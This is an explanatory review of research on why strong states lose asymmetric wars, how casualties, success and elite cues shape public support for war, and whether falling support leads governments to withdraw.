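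In Arreguín-Toft's account, the strong side can attack directly, aiming to destroy or capture the enemy's forces, or resort to barbarism, which means systematically harming civilians and prisoners. The weak side can defend itself directly or fight a guerrilla war. When both sides fight directly, the strong side wins quickly because it has more soldiers and weapons. Guerrillas avoid direct battle, so that advantage counts for much less and the war drags on. Barbarism can beat guerrillas because they depend on civilians for food and shelter. Arreguín-Toft found that strong states won 76 percent of the wars in which the two sides' approaches matched, and that weak ones won 63 percent of those in which they differed. As guerrilla warfare spread in the twentieth century, the approaches differed in more wars, which favoured the weak.

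Public opinion also matters in Arreguín-Toft's account. He argues against Mack that unequal stakes can't explain why some of these wars end quickly and others last for years. The public has time to turn against the government only in a long war, so the choice of strategies decides whether the strong state's lack of interest becomes a problem. But causation could also run the other way. If Merom is right about how little voters tolerate, a democracy may settle on a strategy that can't win, and a scholar who looks only at strategies will attribute the defeat to the generals rather than to public opinion.

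Lyall and Wilson attribute the same trend to the machines that armies began to use after the First World War. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and depend on long supply lines have less contact with local people than soldiers who march and live off the land. They therefore learn less about who the insurgents are, and they harm or alienate people who might have helped them. Arreguín-Toft considers other possible explanations, including the spread of nationalism and of modern small arms. All of these things changed over the same century, so a simple comparison of periods can't separate their effects.

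Sullivan finds that major powers succeed much more often when brute force can achieve their aim. In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), she argues that they still fight for other aims because they misjudge the losses they will suffer. A state that wants to seize or hold territory can estimate its losses because they depend mainly on how strong the two armies are. For example, the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 could count Iraqi tanks. A state that wants its opponent to change its behaviour has to guess how much suffering the opponent will accept before giving in, which no intelligence service can measure reliably. Strong states tend to guess too low, and they quit when their losses outweigh what the aim is worth to them.

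Her argument helps reconcile democracies' high win rate with their failures. Leaders who fear defeat can avoid wars they are likely to lose only if they can identify them in advance. Careful selection should therefore work well for aims that force alone can achieve, such as liberating Kuwait, and badly for aims that depend on the enemy's consent, such as making North Vietnam abandon the South. Vietnam fits her theory only in part, since the officials Downes describes expected a stalemate when they escalated. Autocracies should have as much trouble as democracies with aims that need the enemy's consent, which would help explain why Lyall found no difference between the two.

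### Autocrats who answer to somebody

All of these comparisons between democracies and autocracies assume that autocrats are free to ignore the costs of a war. The political scientist Jessica Weeks disputes this in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She argues that many autocrats depend on officials or officers who can remove them, and that these people punish a leader for losing a war much as voters would. A leader doesn't have to worry about this if he personally controls appointments in the party, the army and the security services, because everyone who could organise a coup then owes his job to him.

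Weeks sorts autocracies by whether elites can remove the leader, and by whether those elites are civilians or soldiers. She expects soldiers to see force as a normal and effective way to settle disputes. She finds that civilian regimes with a strong ruling party are no more likely to start conflicts than democracies are. Military juntas and regimes under one man's control are more likely to start them. Personal dictators also do worse in the wars they start, and they more often stay in power after a defeat.

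Autocracies differ in how easily a leader can be removed after losing a war. Argentina's junta removed its president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, within days of the army's surrender to Britain in the Falklands in 1982. Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War of 1991, faced a large uprising immediately afterwards, and ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Both governments were autocracies on the POLITY scale, but Galtieri answered to his fellow officers, while Saddam answered to almost no one. A similar lack of accountability is one reason Vladimir Putin could keep fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses.

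Regimes are hard to classify from the outside because a leader's hold on his party may become visible only when the party tries to remove him. But if Weeks is broadly right, that would help explain why Lyall found no difference. His autocracies include some in which a committee of officials could force a withdrawal, so they are a poor sample of governments without restraint. A fairer test would compare accountable governments of every kind with personal dictatorships in similar wars of choice. Portugal before 1974 might then count as accountable.

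### Wars that never start

None of these studies can count the wars that a government avoided. In the example of the two leaders with 100 opportunities each, there are 40 such wars. Defeats are also a misleading measure of public pressure. The cautious leader loses four or five wars and the other loses about 25, so a reader who judged by defeats would conclude that the wrong leader was under pressure.

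A democracy's win rate could stay the same even if casualty aversion restrained it more or less than before. If voters stopped caring about deaths, a democracy might start riskier wars and lose more of them, but it might also stay longer in wars it had already started and win a few that it would otherwise have abandoned. The first change would lower the win rate and the second would raise it, so the rate would reflect only their net effect.

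Researchers can look for indirect signs of the wars that democracies chose not to start. Reiter reports that democracies become more likely to start a conflict as the balance of power shifts in their favour, as they should if they choose their wars carefully. This isn't conclusive, because a sensible autocrat would also prefer a weak enemy, and the finding supports Reiter's argument only if autocrats respond less to the balance. Researchers could also compare how often different governments start wars, but they would need to estimate how many opportunities each had. A democracy that started no wars for a decade might have had cautious voters or no tempting targets.

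Records of particular decisions are more useful, although they are harder to collect and combine. They can show whether a leader considered a war, what losses the generals predicted, and whether the fear of losing office came up when he decided against it. Several documented cases of presidents dropping an invasion because they expected too many deaths would be better evidence of this restraint than more data on victories and defeats.

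## Do deaths turn the public against a war, or does failure?

A leader who drops an invasion plan because too many people would die is guessing how voters would react to the deaths. Political scientists have argued about that reaction since the early 1970s. Some think voters turn against a war because soldiers are dying, some think it is because the war is failing, and some think it is because politicians they trust have turned against it.

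### The logarithmic rule

Mueller's equation for Vietnam lowers support by just under 16 points for every tenfold rise in casualties. His equation for Korea, which Janda also reproduces, is nearly the same:

support (in percent) = 114.46 − 14.89 × log₁₀(casualties)

The equation uses the logarithm of casualties, so predicted support falls 15 points with each tenfold increase, from 85 percent at 100 casualties to 70 percent at 1,000 and 55 percent at 10,000. A hundred more casualties lower predicted support by about 0.6 of a point when the total is 1,000 and by about 0.06 of a point when it is 10,000.

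Casualties account for 83 percent of the variation in support across the Korean War polls and 90 percent across the Vietnam War polls. But the estimated drop in support for each tenfold rise in casualties in Korea has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 20 points. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each poll as separate evidence, and two polls taken a month apart mostly measure the same opinions. The wars also look less alike when the equation predicts opposition instead of support. A tenfold rise in casualties added about 19 points to opposition to the Vietnam War and 12 to the Korean War. Mueller attributed part of this difference to Americans answering "no opinion" less often during Vietnam.

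A larger problem is that total casualties can only rise, so Mueller's Korean equation can only predict falling support. Support for the Korean War did not always fall, and once it fell much faster than the equation predicts. In August 1950, 66 percent of Americans thought going into the war had not been a mistake. By December, 39 percent did. For the equation to predict that 27-point drop, casualties would have to multiply by 65. History News Network puts American deaths by that August at 5,000, and 65 times that is 325,000, about nine times the number of Americans who died in the whole war.

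China had entered the war between the two polls and driven the American army back in a series of defeats. Once the army had stopped the Chinese and gone on the offensive, support rose a little, although the number of American dead kept rising. When asked whether sending troops had been right, 55 percent said yes in December, 57 in February and 60 in March. A five-point rise is not much more than the error in a single poll, but support also rose on the question of whether the war was a mistake, from 39 to 43 percent.

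Mueller thought that particular events had barely affected the trends in public support, and over three years of war he may be right. But in the winter of 1950 the public seems to have reacted to defeat. It may instead have reacted to heavy losses that came all at once, which a running total of casualties hides.

### Recent deaths and rising deaths

In *War, casualties, and public opinion* (1998), Scott Gartner and the political scientist Gary Segura went back to Mueller's polls and argued that he had measured the human cost incompletely. If two wars have each produced 20,000 casualties, but one produced 3,000 of them last month and the other 100, Mueller's equation predicts the same support for both. Gartner and Segura added recent casualties to the equation. They found that recent casualties mattered most while the fighting was getting worse, and that the running total explained opinion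 better once losses were slowing down.

Iraq does not fit this pattern. In polls from March 2003 to December 2008, the running total of losses predicts support better than recent losses do, both when violence was growing and when it was easing. It is unclear whether the public had changed or the difference comes from the polls and the statistics.

Experiments can separate the two kinds of loss, because the researcher decides how many soldiers die and when. *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War* (Gartner 2008) reports six experiments with almost 3,000 subjects. Three were about Iraq, two of them with nationally representative samples. The other three were about invented interventions and followed the same people as losses accumulated, so Gartner could analyse how long each person supported the mission. His theory is that people use deaths to judge where a war is heading,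 and that they interpret the latest figure by comparing it with previous months.

Suppose monthly deaths are 10, 20, 30 and 40 in one war and 70, 60, 50 and 40 in another. Mueller's rule predicts more support for the first war, because its total is 100 rather than 220. Gartner expects less support for it, because the latest month is the same in both wars but deaths are climbing in the first, so a reasonable person would expect next month to be worse. His results supported the theory, since recent losses, the trend and the combination of the two all affected approval.

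If Gartner is right, part of the apparent reaction to deaths is a reaction to failure, because people have few other facts to judge a distant war by. His experiments can't show how often people use deaths this way outside a survey. Few citizens follow monthly casualty figures, so a respondent who has just read a neat series of them is unusually well informed.

### Deaths close to home

Most people hear when a soldier from their own town dies. Gartner said in UC Davis' *War Casualties and the Presidential Election* that local deaths get more news coverage, which turns "an abstract number into a loss that is more personal and meaningful". He and Segura found that members of Congress did worse in the 2006 elections if their districts had lost unusually many soldiers shortly before. Other researchers combined many polls with the home states of soldiers who died in Iraq between 2003 and 2006.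 A recent death from a respondent's own state made them more likely to want the troops withdrawn, regardless of the national total. Local deaths also moved opinion more than national ones, though the effect faded quickly.

The president's speeches, the state of the economy and the general progress of the war are the same for everyone in the country on a given day, so they can't explain why opinion differs between towns. This gives comparing places an advantage over comparing dates. Towns that lose many soldiers are different to begin with, because more of their young people enlist, but the week in which a soldier dies is close to random. However, this method only picks up differences between places. If a bad month in Baghdad turns the whole country against the war by the same amount, a comparison of towns will miss it.

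Local deaths could also increase support for a war. Helms et al. (2020), a study of whether local Iraq casualties led shoppers to choose American-sounding brands, cites psychological research in which outside threats, especially images of death, strengthen people's attachment to their own group. A grieving town might decide that leaving would waste the lives already lost. The polling evidence suggests that this reaction is weaker or rarer than the turn against the war, but it may explain why the effect of a local death doesn't last.

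Much of the effect of casualties on public opinion seems to come through news coverage. Musgrave, in *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share*, a review of research on Iraq and American elections, concludes that casualties clearly affected how people judged the president and their legislators, and that local news was mostly responsible. More recent work on Afghanistan tests this directly and finds that battlefield deaths increased both coverage of the war and public demand for withdrawal. When the deaths happened around the time of a major sporting match, the war got less coverage and the deaths raised support for ending it significantly less. Since the sporting calendar has nothing to do with fighting in Afghanistan, this is good evidence that people have to hear about a death before it can change their opinion.

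Public support for a war may depend as much on who dies as on how many die. In *The Casualty Gap* (2010), Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen traced American war deaths to the soldiers' home communities. Communities with lower incomes and less education lost more than their share in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, though poorer places had not in the Second World War. Kriner and Shen also ran survey experiments, in which respondents told about this inequality were willing to accept fewer deaths than others. Many Americans assume that the sacrifice is evenly shared, so the experiments measure how people would react if they learned otherwise. But they do show that a death's effect on support for a war can change, even among voters who have lost nobody. A politician could increase that effect by making unequal losses an issue, even if no more soldiers died.

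### The case that success matters most

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler think voters care most about something other than deaths. Feaver and Gelpi had already claimed in a 1999 newspaper article that the casualty-averse public was a myth. They had asked Americans how many deaths would be acceptable in an invasion of Iraq to stop Saddam Hussein from developing weapons of mass destruction, and the average answer was about 30,000.

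In *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*, an exchange of letters from 2006, Louis Klarevas disagreed with Gelpi and Reifler about what such numbers mean. Klarevas, who taught international relations at New York University, pointed out that the median answer in the 1999 poll was 500 deaths and the most common answer was 100. A few very high answers can pull the average far above both. If five people answer 100, 100, 500, 5,000 and 145,000, the average is about 30,000, although four of the five would accept no more than 5,000. In the 1999 poll, only 46 percent would accept more than 500 deaths, and 25 percent more than 5,000. Gelpi and Reifler replied that Klarevas had taken the average out of context and that a later book discussed the figures at length. The median is still the better guide to when a government would lose majority support.

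Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler related President Bush's approval rating from March 2003 to October 2004 to the logarithm of total American deaths in Iraq, and let the effect of deaths differ between three phases of the war. During the invasion, approval rose despite the losses. During the occupation, after an insurgency had begun, it fell steadily as deaths mounted. After the United States handed formal sovereignty to an Iraqi government in the middle of 2004, American soldiers kept dying at the same rate, but approval stayed at about 50 percent. If deaths alone drove opinion, approval should have kept falling.

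They also asked people in nine surveys how many deaths they would accept to achieve success in Iraq, whether the war had been right and whether it would succeed. Believing the war was right and expecting it to succeed both raised the number of deaths people would accept, and the effect of each belief depended on the other. Expected success had the larger influence. Someone with moderate doubts about whether the United States should have invaded might still accept more deaths if victory seemed very likely. The same researchers found that belief in the war's rightness had more influence than expected success on how people voted in 2004. This makes sense, because a vote can punish a president for a past decision, while the number of deaths a person will accept concerns what to do next.

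A voter may reason as the government does when it decides whether to fight on. Suppose she thinks a certain victory would be worth 5,000 more deaths, and she expects 2,000. If she gives the war a 60 percent chance of success, it is worth 3,000 deaths to her and she supports it. If bad news lowers the chance to 30 percent, the war is worth only 1,500 deaths to her and she wants the troops home, though she still expects 2,000. She would also change her mind if the chance stayed at 60 percent and the expected deaths rose above 3,000. On this view it is a mistake to ask whether deaths or failure turn the public, because failure makes the deaths seem not worth it.

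Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler had written that a president could win over many moderate sceptics by persuading them that victory was very likely. Feaver went to work for the National Security Council, and when Bush gave a major speech on Iraq late in 2005, the *New York Times* described it in a headline as an echo of an analyst's voice. Over the following winter and spring, about 60 percent of Americans disapproved of how Bush was handling the war. The speech may have kept his ratings from falling further, but it produced no lasting recovery.

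The evidence from the three phases is weaker than it looks because it includes no measure of success. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler inferred from the date whether the public thought the war was going well, but other things changed on the same dates. The last phase coincided with a presidential election campaign, which gave Republicans a reason to rally to Bush whatever was happening in Iraq. When the researchers extended the analysis into 2005, they found that deaths had no effect on approval up to shortly after the Iraqi elections in January, but began to reduce it again in the spring. They considered this consistent with their theory, since Bush acknowledged setbacks that year. But almost any pattern is consistent with the theory if researchers can decide afterwards which months were successful. A stricter test would use an independent measure of progress chosen in advance.

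### Klarevas's objections

Klarevas argued that polls on Iraq contradicted the theory that expecting success sustains public support for a war. In December 2005, 60 percent of Americans expected the United States to win, and in June 2006 about 55 percent still expected it to succeed. Yet in the same months around 60 percent disapproved of Bush's handling of the war.

Gelpi and Reifler answered that their theory was about changes in opinion, not levels. Optimism had fallen by about 10 points since October 2004 and by 20 since October 2003. Disapproval had risen by about 10 points since October 2004, matching the fall in optimism.

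This is a fair answer to the claim that the polls refute them, but the match proves little. The American death toll rose by a factor of about two and a half between October 2004 and June 2006. For a rise of that size, Mueller's equations predict that opposition grows by 5 points on the Korean slope and 8 on the Vietnamese one. His rule therefore accounts for about half or about three-quarters of the 10-point rise, depending on the slope, without any reference to success. Two polls taken twenty months apart can't decide between explanations that both predict a rise, and Gelpi and Reifler admitted that looking at Klarevas's chart could not settle the matter.

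Many Americans were unhappy with the Iraq war and still didn't want to leave. Only 30 to 35 percent approved of Bush's handling of it, but in a June 2006 poll, 50 percent wanted to keep the troops there until the situation was stable, while 47 percent wanted to bring them home as soon as possible. Mueller's polls measured whether people thought entering a war had been a mistake, and people who think so don't necessarily want to withdraw. Whether they want to withdraw matters more to a government deciding whether it can keep fighting.

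Klarevas also claimed that opinion shifted when the number of deaths passed a round figure. In November 2003 he predicted that the 500th death would turn the public against the war. The total passed 500 in January 2004, and by April a majority disapproved of Bush's handling of the war. Events fit his prediction, but April 2004 was also the month of the first battle of Fallujah and an uprising in southern Iraq, so a public that cared only about success would have moved the same way.

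In an October 2003 survey, when about 300 Americans had died in Iraq, 15 percent of respondents would accept no more deaths, 24 percent would accept up to 500 in total, and 32 percent would accept more than 500 but fewer than 5,000. In February 2004, just after the 500th death, 23 percent wanted to stop immediately, 31 percent would accept up to 1,000, and 19 percent would accept more than 1,000 but fewer than 5,000. Klarevas read the fall from 32 to 19 percent as a collapse in tolerance. Gelpi and Reifler replied that he was comparing different ranges, since the first began at 500 deaths and the second, asked after the war had passed 500, began at 1,000. People whose limit was between 500 and 1,000 would produce that fall without changing their minds. Gelpi and Reifler added that the share willing to accept at least 5,000 deaths stayed between about 25 and 30 percent across the surveys.

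They are right about the ranges, but the figures also cast doubt on casualty tolerance as a measure. In October 2003, 39 percent said their limit was 500 deaths or fewer. If they meant it, at least 39 percent should have wanted to stop once the total passed 500, but only 23 percent did. The surveys interviewed different people, but sampling error could explain only a few points of that 16-point difference. Many people apparently raised their limit when the war reached it. A government that takes such answers literally would expect the public to give up earlier than it does.

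Tolerance for casualties seems even to have risen in the autumn of 2004, when US deaths in Iraq passed 1,000 and newspapers and politicians dwelt on the number during an election campaign. Gelpi and Reifler report that in June 44 percent of respondents would accept at least 1,000 deaths, and that in October 53 percent would accept at least 1,500. The exact size of the rise is uncertain, because the original article gave the October figure as 50 percent, Klarevas noticed that the October answers added up to 104 percent, and the June survey had asked about a different threshold from the other surveys. But there is no sign that the 1,000th death caused tolerance to collapse.

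Good news from the war did raise support, as Klarevas himself showed. Bush gained 10 to 15 points after American troops captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, and 7 to 10 after the Iraqi elections of January 2005 and again after the killing of the al-Qaeda leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi in June 2006. The first two gains lasted about six weeks each and the last about two. Klarevas distinguishes these passing successes from the belief that the United States would eventually win, which is what Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler say matters. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves their theory's central idea vague, since nobody can observe eventual success while a war is going on.

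His own explanation is that people judge how many deaths victory would be worth by the cause, and weigh that against the deaths they expect. Americans accepted hundreds of thousands of deaths in the Second World War but no more than a few dozen in Somalia in the early 1990s, when the aim was to build a functioning state in a country that few of them cared about.

Mueller reached a similar conclusion about Iraq in his 2005 article *The Iraq Syndrome*. He found that support was falling much faster per casualty than it had in Korea or Vietnam, and he thought this was because Americans saw less at stake. His older equations support his finding. About 2,500 Americans had died by June 2006, which implies roughly 21,000 casualties if seven or eight soldiers were wounded for each death. At that total, the Vietnam equation predicts 32 percent opposition and the Korean one 36 percent. Actual disapproval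 was about 60 percent. That figure comes from a question about Bush's performance, so it isn't strictly comparable, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Mueller's 1971 slopes for Korea and Vietnam matched closely, but they describe those two Cold War conflicts and don't show how much support each death would lose in another war.

### Do people expect success because they support the war?

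Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found that people who expected success accepted more deaths, and concluded that the expectation caused the acceptance. In 2007, Adam Berinsky and James Druckman raised a more basic objection, arguing that the cause could run the other way. People who support a war have a reason to tell pollsters that it will succeed, because few people like to admit supporting a war they expect to fail.

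Expected success could predict support for a war even if it had no effect on support. Suppose everyone judged the war by party, without looking at the battlefield. The president's supporters would back it and say that it was going well, and his opponents would reject it and say that it was going badly. A poll would then find that expected success predicts support almost perfectly. Controlling for party would help, but supporters of the same party also differ in their loyalty to the president, which surveys measure only roughly. Berinsky and Druckman also doubted whether casualty tolerance can be used to measure support. Someone who thinks the invasion was a disaster may accept more deaths to avoid leaving chaos behind, and an enthusiast may name a low number of acceptable deaths because he expects few losses.

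This objection weakens any study that asks people one set of questions at one time. It applies much less to survey experiments, because random assignment spreads prior enthusiasm for the war evenly between those who read that a mission will probably succeed and those who read that it will probably fail. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler ran experiments of this kind for their book *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009) and found that the prospect of success raised support. Gartner also varied the chance of victory in his experiments. Expected success can therefore change whether people support a war, but the experiments don't show how much of the strong relationship in the Iraq polls arose this way and how much was loyalty to Bush.

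The prospect of victory also made a difference to public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam, according to Sidman and Norpoth (2012), who collected longer series of polls than Mueller had, along with the few surveys that asked Americans at the time whether they expected to win. These polls are as open to reverse causation as the Iraq ones, but they make it less likely that the link between success and support was peculiar to Iraq and the bitter party divisions of the Bush years.

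### Following the politicians

In his article on the Second World War and Iraq, summarised in Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*, Berinsky found little evidence that citizens weigh a war's costs against its benefits. He argues that most people instead adopt the views of politicians they trust or oppose those of politicians they dislike. The public is fairly united when leaders of all parties support a war, even if the losses are terrible, but divides along party lines when leaders disagree. Voters who follow politics closely divide the most because they know best where their side stands.

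In a 2004 experiment during the Iraq war, he asked some respondents to estimate how many American soldiers had died and told others the correct number. Learning the number made hardly any difference to what people thought of the war. Gartner's respondents did react to losses, but his experiments gave them different information. People can learn little from a single total about whether a war is getting worse, and a year into this one most Americans already had firm views. Gartner showed people whether losses were recent and whether they were rising, and half of his experiments used invented missions on which no politician had yet taken a side.

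Eric Larson of RAND had found a similar pattern in *Casualties and Consensus* (1996), a study of American wars from the Second World War to Somalia. In his account, people weigh a war's benefits, chances of success and costs, and rely on political leaders to tell them what these are. Casualties reduce support most when leaders are openly divided over whether a war is worth fighting.

A later experiment supports part of this. It gave respondents news of casualties together with competing messages from politicians, who disagreed within parties as well as between them. People who identified with a party were mostly unmoved by news of deaths, but became noticeably more sensitive to it when they saw that their own party was split. Independents responded to the deaths whatever the politicians said. This would explain why support among the president's own voters can barely change through years of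 deaths, then drop sharply soon after a few senior figures in his party come out against the war.

But the theory has to explain why politicians break ranks. Some do so on principle or out of ambition, and many do so because the war is going badly or because people from their district are dying in it. Deaths and failure could then reduce public support by first turning politicians against the war. A poll would show opinion following the politicians, but not what had changed the politicians' minds. Berinsky's evidence is therefore strong on how opinions form from month to month, and weaker on why wars such as Vietnam lose support over several years.

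Baum and Groeling (2010), in *Reality Asserts Itself*, argue that politicians' words and events on the ground both affect opinion, and that their relative weight changes as a war goes on. At the start, people know almost nothing except what leaders tell them, so a government can describe the war more or less as it likes. As months pass, people gather information of their own and become harder to persuade. This fits Iraq reasonably well. Most of the public did not challenge the administration's optimism in 2003, and similar optimism changed few minds in 2006.

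### Where opinion among researchers has settled

Few researchers now defend Mueller's rule in its original form. Althaus et al. (2014), who studied news coverage of five American wars, report that researchers have come to see many influences on support for war and tend to consider recent losses more important than the total. Hardly anyone argues that casualties have no effect, either. Gelpi and Reifler say that casualties do affect support, and that their claim is about the circumstances in which this happens. Klarevas agrees that circumstances matter but thinks the important one is the cause being fought for. The remaining disagreement is over how much each influence matters, which may have no general answer because the weights seem to differ between wars and even between phases of the same war.

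Almost all of this evidence comes from wars in which American soldiers were dying throughout, but the rival theories differ most about wars in which nobody on the stronger side dies. The voter who would accept 5,000 deaths for a certain victory would support a war without friendly deaths at any chance of success above zero, unless she also counts money or the harm to others. If failure only makes deaths harder to accept, a failing war fought by machines should keep most of its support. If people dislike losing for its own sake, as the fall in support during the defeats of late 1950 may suggest, support should drop with or without casualties. If voters mainly follow politicians, support depends on whether politicians still have reason to disagree about a war that kills none of their constituents.

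## Does a fall in public support make governments stop fighting?

A government can keep fighting after it loses public support, because polls don't bind it. Falling support changes policy only when someone can act against the leader. Voters can remove him at the next election, a legislature can refuse him money or permission, and colleagues in his own party can desert him or run against him. A leader who fears any of this may change course before it happens, and outsiders can then rarely be sure why.

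President Truman dropped his bid for re-election in 1952 after losing the New Hampshire primary, and President Johnson dropped his in 1968 when two senators from his own party challenged him. In *Iraq the Vote* (2007), Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver attribute both decisions largely to public disenchantment with the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Voters then gave the White House to the other party both times. Eisenhower accepted an armistice in Korea about six months after taking office, but Nixon kept American troops in Vietnam for four more years, during which more than 20,000 of them died.

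### What casualties cost a president at the polls

President Bush's 2004 campaign is an unusually good test of whether voters punish a leader for casualties, because for more than a century before it, no American president had run for re-election during a controversial war he had begun himself. In *The Electoral Cost of War* (2007), David Karol and Edward Miguel compared Bush's share of the vote in 2000 and 2004 in all fifty states and Washington, D.C., to see whether it grew less in the states that lost the most people in Iraq.

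By election day in 2004, the Iraq war had killed about 1,100 Americans and wounded about 8,500, or 3.4 casualties per 100,000 residents in the average state. Karol and Miguel estimate that each additional casualty per 100,000 lowered Bush's vote share by 0.6 points, so casualties reduced his share by about 2 points in an average state. Given sampling error alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 points. They estimate that without the casualties Bush would have won 52.6 percent of the national vote instead of 50.8, and four more states.

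That is more than 200 votes for each person killed or wounded, too many to come from friends and relatives alone. News coverage probably explains many of these votes. The state's total deaths had a measurable effect but deaths in a voter's own county did not, and nearly half of the articles about a dead soldier in his home state's newspapers appeared outside his local media market.

States with many casualties might have been turning against Bush for some other reason. To check this, Karol and Miguel added to their analysis the casualties each state suffered after the election, which could not have changed any votes. These later casualties had no relation to Bush's results, as expected if the earlier ones lost him votes, though the difference between the estimates for earlier and later casualties falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A comparison between states,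 like one between towns, can't detect a national effect, so the 2 points leave out any nationwide shift toward or against Bush.

Kriner and Shen found a similar loss of votes in the 2006 midterm elections. According to Musgrave, their *Iraq Casualties and the 2006 Senate Elections* (2007) shows that Republican senators lost more than two points in counties where the casualty count was two standard deviations higher, although most counties had not yet lost anyone in battle. The Republicans lost both houses of Congress that November. In January 2007 Bush announced that he would send 21,500 more soldiers to Iraq.

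Kriner and Shen (2020) also found, in *Battlefield Casualties and Ballot-Box Defeat*, that states and counties with higher casualty rates gave Donald Trump more support in 2016, including places that had abandoned the Republicans ten years earlier. In a 2017 draft they estimated that modestly lower casualty rates in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin could have made Hillary Clinton president. By that estimate, her party lost votes over wars that a Republican had started, though she had voted for the Iraq war as a senator. Trump had campaigned against "stupid wars", but his first big decision on Afghanistan, in August 2017, was to send more troops.

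### What a vote tells the leader

Elections are a poor way for voters to tell a government to stop fighting. Gelpi and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans just before the 2004 vote and grouped them by whether they thought invading Iraq had been right and whether they expected the war to succeed. They estimated how likely each group was to vote for Bush, and to support the war even if the American death toll, then about 1,100, reached 1,500.

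| View of the war | Share of respondents | Would vote for Bush | Would accept at least 1,500 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and likely to succeed | 49% | 83% | 89% |
| Right, but likely to fail | 8% | 53% | 34% |
| Wrong, but likely to succeed | 15% | 26% | 40% |
| Wrong, and likely to fail | 29% | 13% | 21% |

People who thought the invasion was right but failing were twice as likely to vote for Bush as people who thought it was wrong but succeeding, yet they were slightly less willing to accept more deaths. A president can therefore win votes from people who are less willing to continue the war than those who vote against him. Most voters also cared more about the economy than foreign policy. In the last survey before the election, 59 percent named the economy as the issue that mattered most to their vote, and 30 percent named foreign policy.

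Some respondents had probably decided that the war was right because they liked Bush, so the influence may also run the other way, as it may between expected success and casualty tolerance.

### Unpopular leaders who stay and unpopular leaders who leave

If falling support ended wars, unpopular leaders would pull out sooner than popular ones. The political scientists Michael Koch and Patricia Sullivan tested this in *Should I Stay or Should I Go Now?* (2010), using 47 military interventions of at least 500 troops that the United States, Britain and France began between 1960 and 2000. They followed the interventions month by month to see what made a government quit, meaning that it withdrew without achieving its main aim, which happened in 15 cases.

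The effect of approval depended on the leader's party. After a ten-point fall in approval, a right-wing leader was 52 percent less likely to stop fighting in a given month, and a left-wing leader was thirteen times more likely to. Koch and Sullivan attribute this to the voters each leader most needs to keep. Right-wing voters care more about national security and are more likely to punish a leader for giving in, while left-wing voters would rather spend the money at home.

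The figure of thirteen is almost certainly too high, because the statistical model behind it has 19 variables and is based on only 15 cases of quitting. Koch and Sullivan also report a simpler model that includes only approval and party. Its coefficients imply that a ten-point fall in approval makes a left-wing leader about 1.8 times as likely to quit and a right-wing leader about a third less likely. The direction is the same in both models, and it held when they left out the failed interventions one at a time. Party therefore probably matters, but the estimated size of its effect is unreliable.

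Koch and Sullivan measured approval of the leader, which can fall because of a recession or a scandal, rather than support for the war. They argue that left-wing leaders respond to a decline in approval during the war. Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister who took Britain into Iraq, kept troops there with approval in the 30s, but his approval was already that low before he sent them, so his case does not clearly contradict their argument.

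Average monthly battle deaths had no significant effect on when governments quit. This is limited evidence against casualty aversion, because the figure is an average over the whole intervention and can't show how a leader reacted to one month of heavy losses. The chance of quitting did rise as elections approached, by about 3 percent with each month closer to the next required election, or nearly 40 percent over a year.

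### The leader who started it

Withdrawal was also more than twice as likely once a different party had taken over the government. Sarah Croco has studied why in most detail. In *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011), she calls leaders culpable if they were in office when the war began, or if they took over during it and have a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Under this definition, Johnson was culpable for Vietnam and his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, would have been if he had won in 1968, but Nixon was not.

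Croco found that the public punishes culpable leaders who lose a war, but not other leaders who lose. Culpable leaders are also more likely to get a favourable result, which she takes as a sign that they have more reason to hold out for one. Her analysis of war outcomes covers 396 leaders in 85 wars, according to *Understanding Leader Behavior*, a presentation of her research.

Two leaders can therefore face the same war and reach opposite decisions. In the earlier worked example, a leader who would lose 20 by admitting defeat stayed in the war because he valued the benefits of fighting on at 72 and the harms at 70. A successor who can blame his predecessor loses nothing by leaving, so he values the benefits at only 60, which is less than the harms. He withdraws, even if he cares about deaths and victory as much as the first leader did.

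Falling support can give a leader who is culpable for a war a reason to escalate. If he expects to lose office whether he withdraws now or is defeated later, he risks little by making a desperate move. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Koch and Sullivan found a hint of it, since governments tended to become more aggressive shortly before they stopped fighting. Prorok extends the argument to civil wars, where culpable leaders have the same reason to prolong a losing fight.

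It is harder to show that culpability itself causes the difference. Leaders often lose office because a war is going badly, so successors from another party tend to inherit worse wars than the ones leaders start. That alone could explain why successors get worse results and withdraw more often. Croco accounts for the balance of forces and the enemy's aims, but these may not capture how hopeless a war already looked when a new leader took over. Nixon also fits the theory poorly, because he could blame his predecessor but still fought for four years.

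Still, the theory fits how many of these wars ended. Public opinion turned against the war, the government later changed, and the new government withdrew its troops. If that is the usual pattern, a war can outlast its public support by several years.

### What Congress can do

Congress can cut off money for a war, but when it did so for Indochina in 1973, American ground troops had already gone home. Ending a war against the president's wishes normally takes two-thirds of both chambers, because he can veto the law. In 2007 the Democrats passed a funding bill with a timetable for leaving Iraq, but Bush vetoed it and the House could not override him. Brookings expected the same obstacle to stop the House's 215–208 war-powers vote against the Iran war (*The political consequences of the Iran war*, 2026).

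Voters don't consistently want Congress to act as a check, either. In 2011, when a Democratic president was intervening in Libya, 79 percent of Republicans and about half of Democrats wanted congressional approval for the use of force, according to the Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) at Florida State University. In 2026, with a Republican president, 48 percent of Republicans and 90 percent of Democrats wanted it.

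Douglas Kriner argues in *After the Rubicon* (2010) that Congress can influence a war without passing a law, by making the war politically damaging for the president. Hearings keep bad news in the papers, and even a failed bill shows the public and the enemy that the country is divided. A president who expects this has a reason to scale down or leave. Kriner found that American military operations since 1945 tended to be shorter when the president's opponents were stronger in Congress.

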